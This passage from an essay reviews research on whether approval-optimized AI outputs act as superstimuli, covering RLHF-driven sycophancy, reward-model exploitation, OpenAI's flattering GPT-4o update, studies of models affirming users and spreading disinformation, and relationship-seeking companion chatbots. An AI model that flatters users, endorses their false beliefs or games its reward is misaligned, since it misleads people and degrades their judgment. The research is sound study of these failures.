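Shapira and colleagues worked out when this process increases sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good judgment. They count an answer as sycophantic if it endorses a false belief the user has expressed. Training makes such answers more common exactly when, among the AI's answers before training, the sycophantic ones have a higher average value of exp(r/β) than the others.

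If the penalty is strong, training makes the AI agree more when agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. If the penalty is weak, the highest-scoring answers have the most influence, so a few agreeing answers with exceptional scores can increase agreement even when correcting answers score higher on average. The size of the effect also depends on how varied the original answers are, because training has little agreement to amplify if the AI almost always corrects a particular mistake.

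Shapira and colleagues measured how often publicly available reward models score agreeing with a user above correcting them. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the AI's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 correcting ones, then scored them all. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts.

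They then had an AI generate several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on the prompts where the reward favored agreement and less common on the others. On most of these prompts the reward favored correcting the user, so optimizing for approval does not always exaggerate agreement.

Shapira and colleagues trace the bias toward agreement to the people who compare answers. If raters tend to prefer agreement over correction, an accurate reward model will learn the same preference. The reward depends on how strongly raters prefer an answer as well as how often. Raters could favor the agreeing answer in most pairs, but if they overwhelmingly reject it in a few, the reward could still favor correction.

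The paper also conjectures that sycophancy will be worse when people rate answers to their own prompts, because they may share the false belief. The theory assumes unlimited comparison data and perfect optimization, so it identifies a cause of sycophancy but cannot predict how large the effect is in a deployed AI.

### Who overrates the answer?

When a bad answer earns a high reward, people may overrate it too, which makes it a superstimulus for them, or only the reward model may overrate it. Lambert mentions AI systems that repeat rare tokens (the pieces of text that language models process) because accidents of training made the reward model score them highly. People are unlikely to rate such text highly. Long, confident answers that are no more helpful are harder to classify because they may also impress people.

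If Shapira and colleagues are right about the origin of sycophancy, people seem to share reward models' preference for sycophantic answers. But they used reward models to score the answers in their experiment, so it does not show how people would have rated the same answers.

Developers can tell the two cases apart by asking new raters to compare answers from before and after heavy optimization. If the reward has risen but the raters like the new answers less, the reward model is overrating them and people are not. If the raters like the new answers more, the answers may really have improved, so developers also need to check their accuracy or usefulness independently. If the new answers are less accurate or useful, people are overrating them.

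A second reward model is not a good substitute for new raters. Lambert describes an experiment in which researchers split a set of human preferences in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then optimized an AI against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, improvements in the AI's score from that reward model stopped carrying over to its score from the other. This method can reveal errors peculiar to one reward model, but an AI that exploited a bias running through the whole set of preferences would score higher on both.

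A reward model is much like Hanson's pigeons, because it learned its preferences from examples of what to favor and what to reject. Human raters are more like Tinbergen's gull chicks, because they had their preferences before the experiment began.

### What would peak shift add?

Goodhart's law is enough to predict that heavy optimization will go wrong, without any animal research. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The warmth example illustrates the law with no mention of rejected answers.

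Exaggeration might be mild if the gradients are bounded, as Hanson's were. Large exaggerations require a gradient that keeps rising, and even then the penalty for leaving the original distribution limits how far the AI moves. In the warmth example, the reward has no peak, but with β = 0.25 the mean rises by only 1 and the answers improve.

Peak shift could predict which qualities the AI will exaggerate, whereas Goodhart's law implies only that a proxy will fail when it is optimized too hard. If reward models behave like Hanson's pigeons, optimized answers should move away from whatever the raters rejected. Suppose two developers use the same preferred answers, but the first pairs them with rejected answers that are curt and the second with rejected answers that ramble. The first should get an AI that says too much, and the second should get one that says too little.

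The simple reward model's arithmetic gives the same prediction, so a positive result would not show that reward models and pigeons work alike. But if both AI systems became long-winded, that would be evidence against the comparison with pigeons.

Evans describes something similar in image networks. A technique called Deep Dream alters a picture to increase the activation of a whole layer of a network. It tends to fill pictures with dogs if the network was trained on a collection that required it to distinguish 120 dog breeds. If the network was trained on photographs of places, arches and windows appear. Evans thinks this reflects the distinctions most important to the network. But the collections also contain different subjects, so the dogs may appear partly because there were so many in the training images. Changing only the rejected answers, while keeping the preferred ones the same, would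 avoid that problem.

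## Do AI outputs optimized for a response act as superstimuli?

Training on approval is a problem only if an AI output is a superstimulus and is also worth less than the response to it suggests. Researchers have most clearly produced such superstimuli for single brain cells, where the second condition hardly applies.

### Images that excite neurons

In a neuroscience counterpart to Deep Dream, a monkey watches a screen while electrodes record neurons in its visual cortex. A generative neural network turns lists of numbers into images, and a genetic algorithm keeps the lists whose images made a neuron fire most, recombines and slightly changes them, and produces a new batch. Ponce and colleagues used this method in 2019 to make images that excited neurons more than large sets of natural photographs did. Xiao and Kreiman evaluated it in *XDream* (2020).

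These images are superstimuli for the neurons, but they are not obviously exaggerations of anything. The generator described in *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* can combine contours, spots, colors and textures without depicting any particular object. It is also hard to name what a neuron prefers. According to *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, most neurons in the visual cortex respond strongly to images with little or no shared meaning, so one cell might respond to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. The recordings also don't show whether the monkey liked an image. A neuron's firing rate is not an estimate of an image's worth, so a high rate can't be an overestimate of that worth.

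*Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) describes Google DeepMind experiments that come closer to human judgment. The researchers made two slightly altered versions of a photograph, such as one of a vase of flowers, so that a neural network classified one version as a cat and the other as a truck. They then asked people to choose the more cat-like version. Most felt they were choosing arbitrarily, since both pictures plainly showed a vase. They still picked the "cat" version more than half the time, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 levels on a scale from 0 to 255.

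Elsayed and Mozer call the influence subtle and report that it was reliably above chance, but they give no percentage. The network confidently mistook the vase for a cat, while people still saw a vase. Sohl-Dickstein, who warned of "manipulative superstimuli", co-wrote the full paper, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues' *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023). The experiments support his warning only slightly. They show that an image optimized against a machine can slightly shift people's judgments in the same direction, but nobody found the altered vase more cat-like than a real cat.

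Earlier experiments had found even less influence. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, people chose labels for images that fool neural networks. Their agreement with the networks fell to near chance once the researchers controlled for factors such as the choice of images and the available labels. The DeepMind comparison was more sensitive because it set two versions of the same picture side by side. The results could therefore both be right if the images do influence people, but too weakly to make them classify the images as the network does.

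### Taste in pictures and stories

Developers also train image generators against reward models. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this imposes one conventional taste on everyone. For example, a reward model called HPSv3 gives Edvard Munch's *The Scream* a score of 5.23. Pictures of everyday subjects by Nano Banana, a Google image generator, average 12.1 with a standard deviation of 2.98, so Munch's painting scores 2.3 standard deviations below their average. About 10,000 other real artworks also scored significantly lower than AI images. Some reward models scored them below even the output of early generators such as DALL-E mini.

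HPSv3 was trained mainly on AI images and photographs, so a shortage of paintings in its training data may explain some of this. Guo and colleagues reply that the cause matters little, because training with a reward that undervalues a style will make generators less likely to produce it.

They also tested what happens when someone wants an unattractive picture. They took 300 ordinary captions and had an AI rewrite them to specify qualities that rating guidelines count as faults, such as blur or poor lighting. Each generator made one image from the original caption and one from the rewritten caption. Reward models then had to pick the image that better fitted the rewritten caption. HPSv3 was right only 38 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. In one case it gave a score of 11.56 to a clear picture of a sunlit tower and 0.17 to a blurred and distorted one, although the caption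 specified blur and distortion. CLIP-L, a model that matches images to text and has no training on preferences, was right 91 percent of the time, so the captions were not too hard to understand. Another reward model, PickScore, was right 85 percent of the time, so the fault is not universal.

Comparing the generators shows the effect of optimization more directly, because some are versions of the same model. Flux Dev's average HPSv3 score fell by 3.2 points when the caption asked for something unattractive. The score of DanceFlux, a version of Flux Dev trained further on an aesthetic reward and a text-matching reward, fell by only 1.1 points. In about 64 percent of cases, the image DanceFlux made in response to a request for something unattractive fitted that request no better than its ordinary image did. Nano Banana's score fell by 9.4 points, so a generator can make attractive pictures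 by default and still follow such requests.

Here, the reward model overrates the pretty pictures. People helped to check which image fitted the caption, but Guo and colleagues did not ask them whether they preferred the AI images to Munch's painting. A prettier image is clearly less valuable to a user who wanted an ugly one, but it may not be less valuable to other users.

Stories offer better evidence about people. Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026), in *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, define kitsch as competent but conventional work that appeals to stock emotions and has little artistic value. They took ten winning stories of about 500 words each from a flash-fiction competition. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, reduced each story to its premise and wrote a new story from that premise without seeing the original. The researchers showed the pairs to 101 readers without saying who or what wrote each story.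 Readers enjoyed the AI story more in 67 percent of ratings and found it kitschier in 59.5 percent.

The second figure combines ratings from readers who disagreed about what kitsch means. Before rating, each reader chose one of four definitions. Readers who defined kitsch as emotionally charged content rated the AI story kitschier 85 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for those who defined it as easy reading and 32 percent for those who defined it as bad art. Readers who chose the easy-reading definition preferred the AI story 80 percent of the time when they thought it was the kitschier of the two, and 52 percent of the time when they thought the human story was.

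Klinge and colleagues review earlier rating studies that had similar results. People judged computer-generated faces more trustworthy than real ones, and rated ChatGPT's answers to medical questions higher than physicians' for quality and empathy. They also liked poems by ChatGPT 3.5 more than poems by well-known poets, apparently because the AI poems were easier to follow.

So people sometimes respond more strongly to AI outputs than to human examples, which Guo and colleagues' scores could not establish. It is less clear whether people overrate the AI outputs. A competition jury had admired the human stories but never saw the AI ones, so its preference between them is unknown, and readers who enjoy an easy story are not mistaken about enjoying it. Klinge and colleagues attribute the appeal to training on human feedback, but they did not compare GPT-4o with a version without this training.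 The AI poems and stories may please readers because they are conventional, which would make them close to typical examples rather than exaggerations of them.

### Flattery

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

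Before releasing the update, OpenAI tested it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' response. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's first statement, in which the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

In this case, people's approval led OpenAI to release a worse product. The case is weak evidence about the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish how much users liked the update or how much more the model flattered them.

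In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues gave 11 other models 3,027 requests for personal advice and measured how often the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. They report that AI affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. This seems to mean percentage points, because on the advice requests the human rate was 39 percent and the models averaged 48 points more, or about 87 percent. According to The Decoder, the least affirming model was 38 points above the human rate and the most affirming was 55 points above it.

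These rates count only replies that took an explicit position, which for the median model were 885 of 3,027, so the 87 percent figure does not apply to everything users told the models. A second test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Cheng and colleagues chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of them. The tests ran from March through August 2025, according to an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025). The models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, so the results describe systems that developers have since replaced. The version of GPT-4o was older than the April update, so sycophancy was common before OpenAI's mistake.

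Three experiments with 2,405 participants then tested how affirmation affects people. In the first two, participants imagined being in a dispute where the Reddit forum had blamed them, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticized their behavior. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Cheng and colleagues instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified.

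People rated the affirming replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. In the first and third experiments, they were also 13 percent more likely to say they would return with similar questions. Affirmation made people more certain that they were right, by 2.04 points on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and 1.04 in the live chats. It also made them less willing to apologize or put things right, by 1.45 and 0.49 points respectively. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 percent of those who had received critical replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received affirming ones.

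This is the best evidence that people themselves, and not only reward models, overrate an AI output. In the imagined disputes, participants gave the higher rating to the reply that contradicted the human consensus and left them less willing to make amends. The live chats are more realistic but harder to interpret, because nobody established who had been at fault, and some participants may have had nothing to apologize for.

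A person could flatter just as strongly, however. In the second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had, although the texts were identical. People rated the reply higher when they thought a human had written it, but its effect on their judgment did not depend on the label. AI differs here in how readily it affirms people.

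The experiments also compared affirmation only with disapproval. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition partly because people often took neutral replies as agreement, and they note that sycophancy probably lies on a continuum. The results therefore can't show whether people keep liking replies more as flattery increases or start to dislike it at some point.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) examines what happens when a model trains on an audience's choices. Two small language models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. An audience of 20 characters, all played by OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, chose between pairs of messages, and the models trained on the majority's favorites. In one version, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou then used GPT-4o to look for harmful content. The table gives the percentage of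 messages with each problem before and after training that included comment prediction.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Populism in election messages | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in election messages | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behavior on social media | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
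| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

Nine of the ten rates rose. The best-known result is a 188.6 percent increase in disinformation, from 1.66 to 4.79 percent of Qwen's social media posts. Llama's disinformation on the same task fell, although its posts also became more popular. The paper's headline comparison for elections can mislead, because it pairs Llama's 4.9-point gain in votes with increases in populism and disinformation from Qwen trained with the other method.

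El and Zou checked one result with real people, who chose the trained Llama's sales pitch over the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent. People therefore shared the simulated audience's preference for the trained model. Deception can explain little of this preference. Misrepresentation rose by about a third of a percentage point, or one extra pitch in 300, which is far too few to raise the win rate 6 points above 50 percent, even if those pitches had won every time. GPT-4o found no misrepresentation in most of the trained model's pitches.

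### Companionship

Companion chatbots are a natural candidate for a superstimulus because they can offer attention and warmth at any hour. Testing this properly requires varying the warmth in steps, as Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They used a steering vector, a pattern that researchers add to a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. The trait was relationship-seeking, which includes humor, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of interest in the user. They added the vector to the language model Llama-3.1-70B at five strengths, from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (intensely relationship-seeking). A separate study with 297 people confirmed that the trait increased steadily along this scale and that the text stayed coherent.

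In the main experiment, 2,028 British adults were to talk to one of the five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. On average, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones, and 5.4 points more likeable. But the ratings were highest at a dose of +0.5 and lower at +1. Attachment and the wish for future AI companionship also peaked at +0.5.

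This is a bounded response, and none of the other studies of people's preferences in this section varied a trait finely enough to detect one. It suggests that an AI trained on accurate ratings of this trait would stop at moderate warmth. But a reward model that had learned only from milder examples could still extend the trend too far. The location of the peak is approximate, because Kirk and colleagues tested just one level beyond it. They compare the drop to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. According to their analysis of 100 models, the median model released in 2025 would be at about +0.28 on the scale, so models could become considerably warmer before people began to object.

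People's first impressions also overstated how much they would keep liking these versions. In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, partly because ratings of the relationship-avoiding versions had risen. Developers who collect ratings of single conversations would measure the larger gap. Participants never rated the relationship-seeking versions as significantly more helpful overall.

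Attachment did not fade in the same way. People who used the relationship-seeking versions reported 6 points more sadness when conversations ended. Sadness also grew over the month in every group, mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose access. About 23 percent of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one additional person would show this pattern.

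The month of conversations did not measurably improve mental health. Relationship-seeking versions improved people's mood after a conversation by about 2.5 points more than the colder versions, though this advantage shrank over time. They made no detectable difference to depression, anxiety, loneliness or general wellbeing. The topic mattered slightly more than the warmth, since people who discussed their emotions with the AI ended the month with marginally worse emotional health than those who discussed politics.

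The warmth therefore increased people's approval and attachment without making them measurably better or worse off. Kirk and colleagues did not compare the chatbots with human company, so their experiment cannot show that people respond more strongly to an AI companion than to a friend.
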